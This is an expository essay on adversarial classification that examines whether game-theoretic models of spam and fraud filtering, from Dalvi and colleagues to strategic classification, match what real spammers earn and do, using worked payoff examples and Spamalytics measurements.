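# Do game-theoretic models of adversarial classification describe real attackers?

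## The question and the ideas it rests on

Adversarial classification is the task of telling malicious items from legitimate ones when attackers can alter the malicious items to avoid detection. The usual first example is email spam. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that measures some features of a message (which words occur in it, how often, whether it carries an image) and labels it spam or legitimate. Engineers train the filter on a large set of messages whose labels they already know, and an algorithm picks the rule that best reproduces those labels. This method assumes that future messages will look like past ones, but spammers have good reason to change theirs to get past the filter. Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a trained classifier labels it legitimate. Attackers also use evasion with malware (harmful software), phishing pages that imitate a bank's login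 page, and fraudulent payments.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a survey of research on attacks against machine learning, describes how spammers and defenders responded to each other. Spammers misspelled the words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like that in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained new classifiers on low-level visual features. Image spam declined after that, though spammers kept inventing other tricks.

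In that history, the defender always reacts after the attacker has moved. Since 2004, researchers have tried to build classifiers that anticipate the attacker's next move. Dalvi and colleagues built the first that year by repeatedly retraining a classifier on attacks they simulated, with no guarantee that the process would converge or that the result would be robust. Others sought a firmer basis in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller lists the moves open to the attacker and the defender and assigns each player a number, called a payoff, for every outcome. The modeller then computes what an attacker seeking the largest payoff would do and which classifier would hold up best against that attacker.

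The payoff is a number the modeller assumes. It is distinct from the attacker's objective, which is what a real spammer wants, such as money, reach or disruption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) defines the payoff as a reward minus a penalty for being detected, while *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the attack's probability of success.

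### A spam game with two templates

A small game shows how such a computation works. A spammer has two message templates. Template A is worth 10 to her if it reaches the recipient, and template B is worth 5. The filter can check for only one template per message. It blocks the template it checks for and lets the other through. For each message, the spammer chooses which template to send and the filter's operator chooses which to check for, neither knowing the other's choice.

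| | Spammer sends A | Spammer sends B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter checks for A | 0 | 5 |
| Filter checks for B | 10 | 0 |

Each number is both the spammer's payoff and the operator's loss. A game in which the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss is called zero-sum.

A best response is the move with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the filter always checks for A, the spammer's best response is B, which earns her 5. If the spammer always sends B, the operator's best response is to check for B. The spammer's best response is then to send A, and the operator's is to check for A again, so no pair of fixed moves is stable.

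The way out is for both players to randomise. Let q be the probability that the filter checks for A. A message from template A then gets through with probability 1 − q and earns the spammer 10(1 − q) on average, while a message from template B gets through with probability q and earns 5q. Whenever one of these figures is larger, the spammer will send that template, so the operator's expected loss is the larger of the two. With a coin toss (q = 1/2) the figures are 5 and 2.5, and the loss is 5. With q = 4/5 they are 2 and 4, and the loss is 4. As q rises the first figure falls and the second grows, so the larger of them is smallest where they meet:

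10(1 − q) = 5q, which gives q = 2/3 and an expected loss of 10/3 per message.

The same reasoning gives the spammer's best strategy. If she sends A with probability p, the operator loses 5(1 − p) on average when the filter checks for A and 10p when it checks for B. The spammer can count on the smaller of these amounts, which is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. Her expected payoff is again 10/3.

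These two probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. When the filter's probability is 2/3, the spammer earns 10/3 from either template, so she gains nothing by changing her mix. The operator likewise loses 10/3 with either check when the spammer's probability is 1/3.

For any two values a and b in place of 10 and 5, the filter checks for A with probability a/(a + b), the spammer sends A with probability b/(a + b), and the loss is ab/(a + b). Calculating these requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs, not just that the spammer prefers A.

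The spammer sends her more valuable template, A, only a third of the time, which surprises most people when they first see the solution. She holds back because the filter watches for A more closely, and if she used A more often, the operator would gain by watching for it even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive in a similar position. He can cross a river by a safe bridge, by one where falling rocks kill a tenth of those who cross, or by one where cobras kill a fifth, and an armed pursuer waits unseen at one of the three. In equilibrium he takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocky one with 40/121 and the cobra bridge with 45/121. He takes the safe bridge least often because the pursuer is most likely to be waiting there.

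The filter's mix of 2/3 and 1/3 is also a minimax defence, the defence with the smallest worst-case loss over all the moves that the model allows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* traces the reasoning behind minimax to von Neumann and Morgenstern. It requires no guess about a particular attacker. Because the attacker gains what the defender loses, the defender finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, minimax strategies are also Nash equilibrium strategies, and vice versa.

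So far neither player has seen the other's strategy. A mail provider can seldom count on that, since anyone can open an account, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. A Stackelberg game models this situation by having one player commit to a strategy first and the other best-respond to it. If the operator commits to the probabilities and the spammer learns them, the outcome stays the same, because at q = 2/3 knowing them doesn't help her. If she could see the check chosen for each message before sending it, randomising would be pointless, and the operator could do no better than always check for A and lose 5. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the result about committing to probabilities to a much richer model with several types of attacker. In that model too, the defender's equilibrium strategy must be a minimax strategy,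 and so must any strategy the defender would commit to in the Stackelberg version.

### What Biggio and Roli asked

Every step above follows from the table, which is invented. Biggio and Roli raise this difficulty in their survey of defences. They consider the game-theoretic work more rigorous than the earlier heuristics because it states conditions under which a unique equilibrium exists. Those conditions come with the assumption that each player knows everything about the opponent and the game. They write that it is an open issue how far the computed attacks represent practical ones, because adversarial learning is "not a (board) game with well-defined rules" and real attackers may have different goals from those in the models. They suggest checking the models against observed attacks and correcting them to fit.

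*Wild Patterns* cites two short magazine articles on the open issue. Wooldridge (2012), in *Does Game Theory Work?*, weighs the evidence for reading game theory descriptively, as an attempt to predict what people will do, and normatively, as advice on how to act. Cybenko and Landwehr (2012), in *Security Analytics and Measurements*, discuss why security needs measuring and what a measurement means when an adversary keeps reacting. Both articles are relevant, but neither studies what spammers or malware authors do, so the remark in *Wild Patterns* is best read as a justified doubt and not as a finding.

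Modellers have since raised the doubt themselves. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) argues that existing game models overestimate real adversaries because they can produce a perfect adversary, whose malicious data is indistinguishable from legitimate data. For example, a spam message rewritten to match an honest newsletter word for word would pass any filter, but it would no longer advertise the spammer's product.

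In a board game such as chess, the rules fix which moves are legal, when each player moves, and what counts as winning. Both players know these rules before they start, and both see every move.

Spam has no fixed list of moves, no turn order and no single definition of winning. Spammers found that they could put their words into a picture, a move that nobody had told the designers of text filters to expect. A model written in 2004 with a list of word changes as the attacker's moves would not have included it. A provider updates its filter when it likes, and a spammer may send a million messages between two updates or give up halfway. A delivered message may be worth a great deal to a spammer who lives on sales and nothing to one whose client pays by the number sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that, in human dealings generally, people are rarely told the structure of the game they are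 in, still less the other players' payoffs, and have to form conjectures and test them.

The lack of a rulebook also makes the theory's definitions less clear. In *What's wrong with game theory*, an economist's blog post, John Q (2005) objects mainly to the idea of a strategy. A Nash equilibrium requires that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. In chess, a strategy is a complete plan over known positions, so "keeping to it" has a clear meaning. The meaning is much less clear for a spammer whose plan includes thinking of something new.

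Even when a game's rules are fixed and fully known, an equilibrium can fail to describe how people play. Zermelo showed in 1913 that chess has a solution, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no chess player can calculate it. Players instead look at a few promising lines and judge the positions at the end of them.

### Three claims in one question

In one sense, a model describes real attackers if it predicts what they do. The two-template model predicts that one message in three will come from template A. A mail provider could test this by counting the messages that come from each template.

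The count is less decisive than it seems, because the model's prediction depends on the payoffs the modeller assumes. Suppose the provider finds only template A. A defender of the theory can answer that B must have been worthless to this spammer, and that with the right payoffs the model fits perfectly. The Internet Encyclopedia calls payoffs the most contentious part of building a game and reports critics' complaint that such repairs leave the theory with no content. It also quotes the economist Jörgen Weibull's observation that even laboratory experimenters usually just hypothesise what their subjects prefer. Some theorists accept the critics' conclusion. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, game theory is mathematics that no observation could refute, and equilibria are tools for analysis. Models of spammers can still be wrong on that reading, because they add specific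 payoffs and moves to the mathematics. But their predictions can be tested only if the modeller writes down the payoffs before looking at the attacks.

A different claim is that a defensive filter built using the model stops more later attacks than one built without it. This is close to Wooldridge's normative reading, with the defender taking the advice.

The most modest claim is that the model bounds the damage, so that no attacker can cause a loss greater than the computed figure. Biggio and Roli describe tests against an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the algorithm and its final settings as a worst-case evaluation that gives empirical upper bounds on how far the classifier's performance can fall. Because these bounds come from simulated attacks, they hold for weaker attackers only if the simulation comes close to the worst attack available.

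The small game shows that one of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a spammer sends only template A because her client pays for nothing else. The prediction that she sends A one time in three is badly wrong. The bound still holds, because with the filter checking for A two thirds of the time, the operator loses 10 × 1/3 = 10/3 per message, exactly the computed figure. The model's advice was poor, since an operator who had known this spammer would have checked for A every time and lost nothing.

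Suppose the prediction is right and the spammer sends A one time in three. Always checking for A then gives an expected loss of 5 × 2/3 = 10/3, the same as randomising, and is simpler to run, so an operator who trusts the prediction might well choose it. Once the spammer notices, she sends only B, which makes the prediction wrong and raises the loss to 5.

The bound fails most easily when the attacker has a move that is missing from the list. If the spammer also has a template C, worth 8, and the filter has no check for it, every copy arrives and the operator loses 8 each time, well over twice the supposed maximum.

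A defence can also work even if the model behind it doesn't resemble any real attacker. Biggio and Roli report a result by Xu and colleagues on linear support vector machines, a kind of classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Training one against worst-case changes of limited size to its data is mathematically the same as adding a standard penalty on large weights. Engineers use such penalties anyway, to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. If a classifier trained this way does well against real spam, that is weak evidence that spammers make the worst-case changes that the derivation assumes.

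Biggio and Roli's remark raises doubts about both objectives and rules, which do not threaten the three claims equally. If a spammer wants something other than the assumed payoff, the prediction is the first claim affected. The bound in the two-template game barely depends on what she wants. It requires 10 and 5 to be correct as the operator's losses and the list of templates to be complete, so an unlisted move threatens it far more than a misjudged motive. Models that drop the zero-sum assumption can lose this protection against misjudged motives, because the defender may then choose a classifier by predicting what an attacker with particular goals will do, and any mistake about those goals affects the choice of classifier.

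## How the models write down an attacker

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss. In any other game, the modeller has to define it separately by deciding what the attacker gains and what lowers her payoff. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) did this for spam. The spammer starts with a message she wants to send and gains a fixed amount if it gets past the filter. She can edit the message first, but each edit lowers her payoff. Later modellers changed what the attacker gains, what lowers her payoff and who moves first.

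### A price for every change

Write x for the original message, described by its features, and x′ for the version the spammer sends. Her payoff is

U(label the filter gives x′) − W(x, x′).

U is her earnings, which are higher when the filter labels the message legitimate. W, the cost function in her payoff, adds up a separate cost for each feature she alters and is zero if she leaves the message alone. She edits the message only if some change would get it past the filter and cost less than delivery is worth to her. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer won't change her emails so much that they no longer help sell the product.

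To find the easiest disguise, the attacker needs to know how the filter classifies messages. The filter uses naive Bayes, which was then the usual method for spam filtering. It estimates from labelled emails how much more likely each word is to appear in spam than in legitimate mail. It then adds up the logarithms of these ratios, treating words as if they occurred independently. The total, known as the log-odds, is high for messages that look like spam, and the filter blocks a message when it exceeds a threshold.

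The threshold depends on how much the operator loses from each kind of mistake. In one of the paper's settings, the operator gains 1 for every correct label, loses 1 for every spam delivered and loses 10 for every legitimate email blocked. Under the paper's formula, the filter then blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the loss for blocking a legitimate email is 1,000, the ratio rises to 500.5.

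Suppose a message's log-odds are 3 above the threshold. The spammer has a list of possible changes, each of which lowers the log-odds by a known amount at a known cost. She wants the set with the lowest total cost that lowers the log-odds by at least 3. This is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computing, but rounding the log-odds to whole steps makes it manageable. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage.

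The predicted disguise depends heavily on how the model penalizes changes to a message, even when the filter and the spammer's aim stay the same. Suppose the spammer is writing to a mailing list for linguists. Adding "phonological" would lower the log-odds by 3.2, "noun" by 1.6 and "verb" by 1.5. To get past the filter, she needs either "phonological" or both of the shorter words. If the penalty is 1 per added word, she adds "phonological", for a penalty of 1 instead of 2. If the penalty is 0.1 per letter, she adds "noun" and "verb", which together lower the log-odds by 3.1 for a penalty of 0.8 instead of 1.2.

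Dalvi and colleagues used both of these pricing rules in their experiments. In a third scenario, the spammer replaced words with synonyms from a lexical database at a price of 1 each. A delivered spam was always worth 20 to her, enough to pay for about 20 words or 200 letters. The authors argued that adding words suits a spammer who won't change her sales text, and that synonyms preserve its meaning. They gave no such argument for the value of 20 or for the prices, none of which came from spammers' financial records, and they called paying by length hypothetical.

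The model also assumes that the spammer knows the filter's learned probabilities and the operator's costs, and that the operator knows the spammer's payoffs. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice but expected that each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They kept a cost function that adds up per-feature costs, but their attacker has to reverse-engineer the classifier.

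### One round of adjustment

Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of their game exists in a special case, where each possible change of one message into another either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, they found computing an equilibrium infeasible because the number of possible strategies grows too quickly as features are added. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic" here, and standard theory doesn't cover how to play against an opponent who doesn't.

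The model is limited to a sequence of best responses. The operator first trains an ordinary filter on mail the spammer hasn't altered. The spammer then finds her best disguises against that filter, believing that the operator doesn't know about her. Finally, the operator works out the best filter against those disguises.

In this last step, the operator recalculates only the probability of seeing a given message among spam. The corresponding probability for legitimate mail stays the same because legitimate senders change nothing. The new probability of x′ is the sum of the old probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would turn into x′, including x′ itself if she would send it unchanged. A message that only just passes the old filter may be the easiest disguise for hundreds of different originals. Their probabilities add up, so the new filter may block it.

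Under the same formula, a rational spammer never sends a message unchanged if the old filter would block it and an easy disguise exists. The new filter therefore assigns that message zero probability among spam and labels it legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues noted the benefit that innocent emails resembling crude spam are no longer blocked. But the filter also lets through messages from a spammer who doesn't bother with disguises, so it depends on attackers being as clever as the model assumes.

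One collection used in the experiments held 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate email set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the simulated spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the adjusted filter missed 93. When the spammer substituted synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted filter missed 164. The simulated attacks came from the same algorithm that the adjusted filter was built to expect, so the results show how much a filter can gain when its model of the attacker is correct. They don't show whether real spammers choose their words this way.

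Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep playing, with the spammer allowed only to add words. She adds the words the filter rates most innocent, so those words become common in spam and the filter stops rating them as innocent. In the next round she avoids them, they become rare in spam, and the filter rates them as innocent again. The operator's results kept alternating between two values. The same thing happens in the two-template game when neither player randomises.

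### Shifting all the mail at once

Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer wanted a game with a proper solution. They published two versions with the same kinds of payoff but a different order of play. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the operator commits to a filter and the sender responds to it. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012), both sides move at the same time.

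Their attacker is a strange creature. A single player stands for all senders of email, honest and dishonest, and its move is to shift the whole body of mail away from what the training sample looked like. In the calculation, each training email x moves to a new position x′ in the space of features. The filter gives an email the score w·x, the sum of its features multiplied by the filter's weights w, and blocks it if the score is positive. If all emails matter equally, the sender tries to minimise the average over all emails of

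ℓ(w·x′) + (ρ/2) ‖x′ − x‖².

The sender's payoff is the negative of this cost. The loss function ℓ grows with the score, so the sender wants low scores. The second term penalises the squared distance the email has moved, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The operator minimises a cost of similar form, made up of a loss for misclassifying the shifted emails and a penalty on large weights.

The attacker's and defender's goals conflict but are not exact opposites. Brückner and his co-authors give the example of a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details and an email provider that wants to catch spam with few false alarms. They therefore consider minimax defences often too pessimistic.

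In the Stackelberg version the sender sees w before moving. Its best response has a simple form: every email moves in a straight line against the filter's weights,

x′ = x − (s/ρ) w,

where s is the slope of ℓ at the email's new score. Cheap changes (a small ρ) mean long moves. With the simplest loss, ℓ(z) = z, the slope is always 1, and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ.

For example, take a filter that uses only two words, with a weight of 2 for "free" and −1 for "meeting", and let ρ be 4. An email that contains "free" once and doesn't contain "meeting" has a score of 2. The attacker's best response subtracts half of "free" and adds a quarter of "meeting", which lowers the score to 0.75. Nobody can write an email that contains half of one word and a quarter of another. The best response is a feature-space attack, which changes the numbers given to the classifier and not the item itself. The theorem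 that makes this game solvable requires every point in the feature space to correspond to some email, and word counts don't meet that condition.

The operator moves first and has to choose weights by anticipating how the sender will respond. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the operator prepares for the most damaging one. Nested optimisation problems like this are hard to solve even when everything is linear. The theorem replaces the inner problem with an equation for each email. The resulting problem is still hard in general, but standard software can find a good local solution when the losses are smooth enough.

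For the simplest loss, the solution is a support vector machine with modified margins. An ordinary support vector machine is trained to keep every email at least a distance of 1 from the boundary, on a scale set by its weights. The game changes this margin to 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail, where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ is the amount by which the sender can lower an email's score. The larger margin for spam leaves room for it to move towards the legitimate side. As the sender's penalty for changing emails increases, κ shrinks to zero and the classifier becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

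Brückner and Scheffer considered three losses for the sender. One makes the sender gain exactly what the operator loses on each classification, though changing an email still counts against the sender. They justified the other two, the linear loss and the curved logistic loss, by saying that senders mainly care about not having their email blocked. The logistic loss levels off once an email has a safely low score, so honest senders have little reason to change anything. When ρ was 4, the computed response added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, while legitimate emails gained 1.4 and lost 1.6. When ρ was 1,024, even spam gained and lost less than one word on average.

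The cost of editing an email therefore matters a great deal, and they had no independent figure for it. They approximated it by squared distance without giving evidence that spammers' costs behave like that. In their trials on real email, they weighted all emails equally "in the absence of prior knowledge" and tuned the regularisation parameters, including ρ, by cross-validation. Cross-validation picks the values that make a filter perform best on held-back training emails. It can find a useful ρ, but it does not estimate what an edit costs a spammer.

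### When both sides move at once

A sender who can see the filter's weights knows more than most senders do. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit card companies don't publish full descriptions of their security measures, so the Stackelberg game is usually too pessimistic. In their 2012 game, by contrast, neither side sees the other's move, though each knows the other's cost function and possible moves exactly.

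The solution is a Nash equilibrium made up of one fixed filter and one fixed shift of the mail, with no randomising. Such a game may have no equilibrium or several. Having several is dangerous, because if the operator follows one and the sender another, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues conclude that playing an equilibrium strategy is reasonable only if there is exactly one, and much of the paper works out when that is so. (An earlier attempt by two of the authors contained a flawed proof, which the third, Christian Kanzow, found.)

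At least one equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. The losses must be smooth and convex (never curving downwards), each player's penalty for extreme moves must grow steadily steeper, and the possible moves must form a bounded region without gaps. Word counts also break the last condition, because a word can occur once or twice but not one and a half times. The authors respond that filling in the gaps gives the sender too much freedom, so the resulting filter will typically be more defensive than necessary, though still less so than a worst-case filter.

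To guarantee a unique equilibrium, the two players' losses must also have the same curvature at every score. The logistic loss meets this condition. For a spam message with score z, the operator's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the sender's is log(1 + eᶻ). As z rises, the operator's loss falls and the sender's rises, but the difference between them is z, which is linear, so they have the same curvature everywhere. Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction.

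The penalties also have to be strong enough. With logistic losses and equally weighted emails, it suffices that the operator's penalty on large weights, multiplied by the sender's penalty ρ for changing emails, is at least 1. If the sender's penalty is small, say ρ = 1/4, the operator's penalty must be at least 4 to meet this condition. Machine learning engineers ordinarily do something similar, constraining a classifier more when they expect future data to differ from the training data. Another condition concerns how the sender's penalties for different emails interact. It holds if the penalty for changing one email doesn't depend on how the others are changed.

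These conditions shaped the payoff. Brückner and colleagues mention a possible loss for the sender that is 1 for a blocked email and 0 for a delivered one. That loss jumps at the boundary, so it is neither smooth nor convex and the theorem doesn't apply. They replaced it with the logistic loss, or with a new one built from a cosine curve. The replacement is defensible as an approximation, but they made it for a mathematical reason. Under the logistic loss, a blocked email with a score of 5 gives the sender a loss of about 5.0, and one with a score of 1 gives a loss of about 1.3. A spammer would see no difference between the two, because both land in the junk folder.

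Even with a unique equilibrium, the advice to play the Nash strategy holds only if the attacker behaves as the model assumes. Brückner and Scheffer had already warned that the strategy may be a poor choice if the attacker can probe the filter or doesn't act rationally. Their Stackelberg game doesn't require a unique equilibrium or an attacker who can find one, but it still assumes that the attacker minimises the cost given in the model once the filter is known.

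### A reward that detection cannot take back

In the games so far, the attacker has an original message and pays for departing from it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* drops the original. The attacker chooses any item v from a finite list, and each item has its own reward R(v). A watered-down attack needs no editing cost because it simply has a lower reward. The attacker's payoff is

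R(v) − c_d if the classifier detects the attack, and R(v) if it doesn't.

The attacker keeps the reward even when caught, and the penalty c_d is the same for every attack. The defender doesn't know whether an item comes from an attacker, which happens with probability p, or from an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a fixed pattern. The defender's expected loss is the attacker's gain, weighted by p, plus c_fa for each false alarm, weighted by 1 − p. Both sides know all these numbers and choose at the same time.

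Brückner and his co-authors fixed the type of classifier in advance, but here the defender may use any rule that sorts items into two groups. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible items and 2 to the power of 1,024 such rules. The main theorem shows that the defender needs only rules of the form "flag every item whose reward to the attacker is at least t". There are at most 1,025 of these, and in most cases the defender should choose t at random.

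As in the two-template game, an attacker who mixes several attacks must earn the same from each, so an attack worth r more than another must have a detection probability that is higher by r/c_d. The defender can produce these differences by choosing the threshold at random, with the probability of each threshold (except those at the ends of the range) proportional to the step in reward at that point.

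The attacker's probabilities come from the defender's side of the bargain. The defender is willing to flag an item only some of the time if the expected gain from catching attackers equals the expected cost of false alarms:

p × (attacker's probability of choosing v) × c_d = (1 − p) × (ordinary user's probability of v) × c_fa.

The attacker therefore uses the attacks that the defender sometimes flags in the proportions found in ordinary behaviour. She uses only the most rewarding part of the range.

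In a small example, an app store screens new apps, and one developer in five is malicious. As before, a bold malicious app earns its developer 10 and a mild one earns 5. She loses 10 if the store detects it. A tenth of honest apps look like the bold version, and the rest look like the mild one. The store loses 5 for each false alarm.

In equilibrium the store flags bold-looking apps half the time and never flags mild-looking ones. The attacker then earns 10 − 10/2 = 5 from a bold app and 5 from a mild one. She chooses the bold version one time in five, because at that rate the store's gain from flagging bold-looking apps, 1/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 0.4, equals its loss from false alarms, 4/5 × 1/10 × 5 = 0.4. If the store flagged mild-looking apps, it would gain 1.6 and lose 3.6.

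If a bold app is worth only 8 to the attacker instead of 10, the store should flag bold-looking apps with probability 3/10 instead of 1/2, but the attacker still chooses the bold version one time in five. The store's costs determine how often she does so, so counting bold and mild attacks at this equilibrium would not reveal whether her reward was 10 or 8. The store needs to know the reward because it determines how often the store should flag.

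In this game, the attacker's reward function R determines the shape of the classifier's boundary, whereas a standard method such as logistic regression uses a fixed shape whatever the attacker wants. A defender with the wrong R would therefore rank items by the wrong quantity, no matter how much data they had on ordinary users.

The paper gives unusually frank reasons for its choice of payoff. It describes the guaranteed reward and the equal detection cost for both sides as technically important, because they make the game almost zero-sum and so allow the analysis. It also describes the constant penalty as instrumental in getting the result about thresholds. It then discusses where these assumptions hold. They fail for email spam, since a blocked message is never read and earns nothing. They fit fake news and malicious apps better, because publishers and developers profit before anyone removes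 their work, and removal costs them roughly the income they would have made later. They fit tax fraud badly, because the fine usually depends on the amount hidden.

These plausibility arguments have no earnings data behind them, but they still show where not to use the model. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* calls the guaranteed reward and fixed penalty unreasonable for bank fraud, and instead uses payoffs that can vary freely with the attack, whether it is detected, and the type of attacker.

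### Strategic classification

A parallel line of work starts from people who are not criminals. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, studied decisions such as loans and university admissions, where applicants can change their features to get a favourable result. They call the decision-maker Jury and the applicant Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, whose true features are x, then presents features y chosen to maximise

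f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a rejected applicant changes only if some accepted y costs less than that (at exactly 2 she is indifferent). Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

The formula is close to that of Dalvi and colleagues, with a benefit for getting the label the applicant wants minus a penalty for changes. The order of play differs because Jury commits to a classifier first, knowing that applicants will see it and respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. Qualified applicants adapt as well as unqualified ones.

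Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600. Raising a score costs an applicant 0.04 per point and doesn't make them more likely to repay. A loan is worth 2 to each applicant, so they will raise their score by up to 50 points to get one. If the bank sets its cutoff at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or more gets a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only those who start at 600 or more do. The bank then lends to the right people, but an applicant who starts at 610 has to spend 1.6 to get a loan they already deserved.

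This shift of the cutoff works because the cost function is what Hardt and his co-authors call separable. Such a function equals a number that depends only on y minus a number that depends only on x, or zero when that difference is negative. People then differ in how far they can move up a single scale, and Jury only has to choose a cutoff on it. Hardt and his co-authors give efficient algorithms that learn a nearly optimal classifier from examples when the cost function is separable. They also prove that for arbitrary cost functions, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general.

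"Strategic Classification" defends separable costs as a natural class. The assumption is easy to accept for a credit score but harder to accept for spam, where a message can get past a filter in quite different ways that have no common scale. As in the other models, the cost function is given at the outset, and Jury knows it.

### The assumptions side by side

The modellers based none of these payoffs on records of what attackers earned or paid. They argued for the general form, usually in a sentence or two about what a spammer or fraudster would want, and then chose the numbers and exact functions themselves. In the games with a proven solution, they were often limited to functions for which the proof works.

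All five attackers also make the best choice given their information, but they have different information. Dalvi's spammer mistakenly believes that the operator isn't expecting her.

| Model | Goal | Moves | Order and knowledge | Rationality and solution | Where the payoff came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Delivery, minus the price of each change | Change features of a message, such as adding words or swapping synonyms | Attacker sees the ordinary filter and knows all costs; the operator then adjusts | Cheapest disguise that works; one best response each | Moves argued for; values and prices set by hand |
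| Brückner and Scheffer | Low scores, minus squared distance moved | Shift every email anywhere in feature space | Operator commits; sender sees the weights | Exact best response; Stackelberg equilibrium | Wish for delivery argued for; distance cost assumed; price tuned on training emails |
| Brückner and colleagues | The same | Shift every email within a bounded region without gaps | Both move at once, knowing each other's costs | Both play the unique Nash equilibrium | All-or-nothing loss replaced to satisfy the theorem |
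| *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* | Reward of the attack, minus a fixed penalty if detected | Choose any item from a finite list | Both move at once, knowing all parameters | Randomised Nash equilibrium | Argued for some uses; chosen partly to make the game nearly zero-sum |
| Hardt and co-authors | Acceptance, minus the cost of changing features | Present any features, at a cost | Jury publishes the classifier; Contestant sees it | Exact best response; Stackelberg equilibrium | Cost function taken as given; separable form makes learning efficient |

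## What real attackers are trying to get

In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer received a utility of 20 for every message that got past the filter. A real spammer earns nothing until a recipient buys something, types in a password or runs an infected file, and hardly any recipients do. The other models also stop at the classifier's decision or assign a single value to everything that follows. Researchers have measured some of what happens after a message gets through, mostly by infiltrating criminal operations or buying from them.

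### From a delivered message to a sale

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues made the best-known measurement in *Spamalytics* (2008), a study of Storm, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that sent spam on its operators' orders. They ran eight infected machines that passed orders from Storm's servers to the computers sending the mail. They changed the orders on the way so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, and counted the visitors. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, a fake postcard and an April Fool's message, tried to get people to install Storm's software.

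| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Messages a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The researchers took no money and counted a purchase when a visitor reached the payment page. Each purchase took about 12 million emails. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about 1/300 of a cent for each email that a mail server accepted.

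The campaign may still have been profitable. Kanich and his co-authors estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in revenue of around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. The spammer probably paid half of that to the business that supplied the drugs and handled payments. At the going rate of just under $80 per million emails, hiring someone to send the measured messages would have cost more than $25,000, so delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to make a profit. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves, because it targeted almost the same mix of email domains as the infection campaigns did. Their main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

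Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their rates to justify assumptions about other spam. Reported rates vary enormously. A 2003 newspaper investigation gave an anecdotal figure of about 3,600 sales from ten million messages for a single spammer, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate.

Several of the same researchers later estimated how many orders whole businesses received. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, relies on the fact that many spam-advertised shops number their orders in sequence. If a researcher buys something on Monday and again on Friday, the difference between the two order numbers shows how many orders other customers placed in between. From 156 purchases of their own and some order numbers from a forum, the researchers estimated that seven pharmacy businesses received more than 82,000 orders a month and three sellers of counterfeit software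 more than 37,000. These are upper limits, because a shop assigns the number before the customer's payment clears. They also estimated that some businesses took in well over $1 million a month.

Businesses advertised through spam pay outside advertisers, many of them spammers, a commission on each sale, typically 30–50% for drugs. On one business's forum, advertisers complained about orders that had not cleared and quoted the order numbers, which is unusually direct evidence of what spammers want. They are paid only when the customer's payment settles, so if a bank refused the payments, they would earn nothing even if every message reached an inbox.

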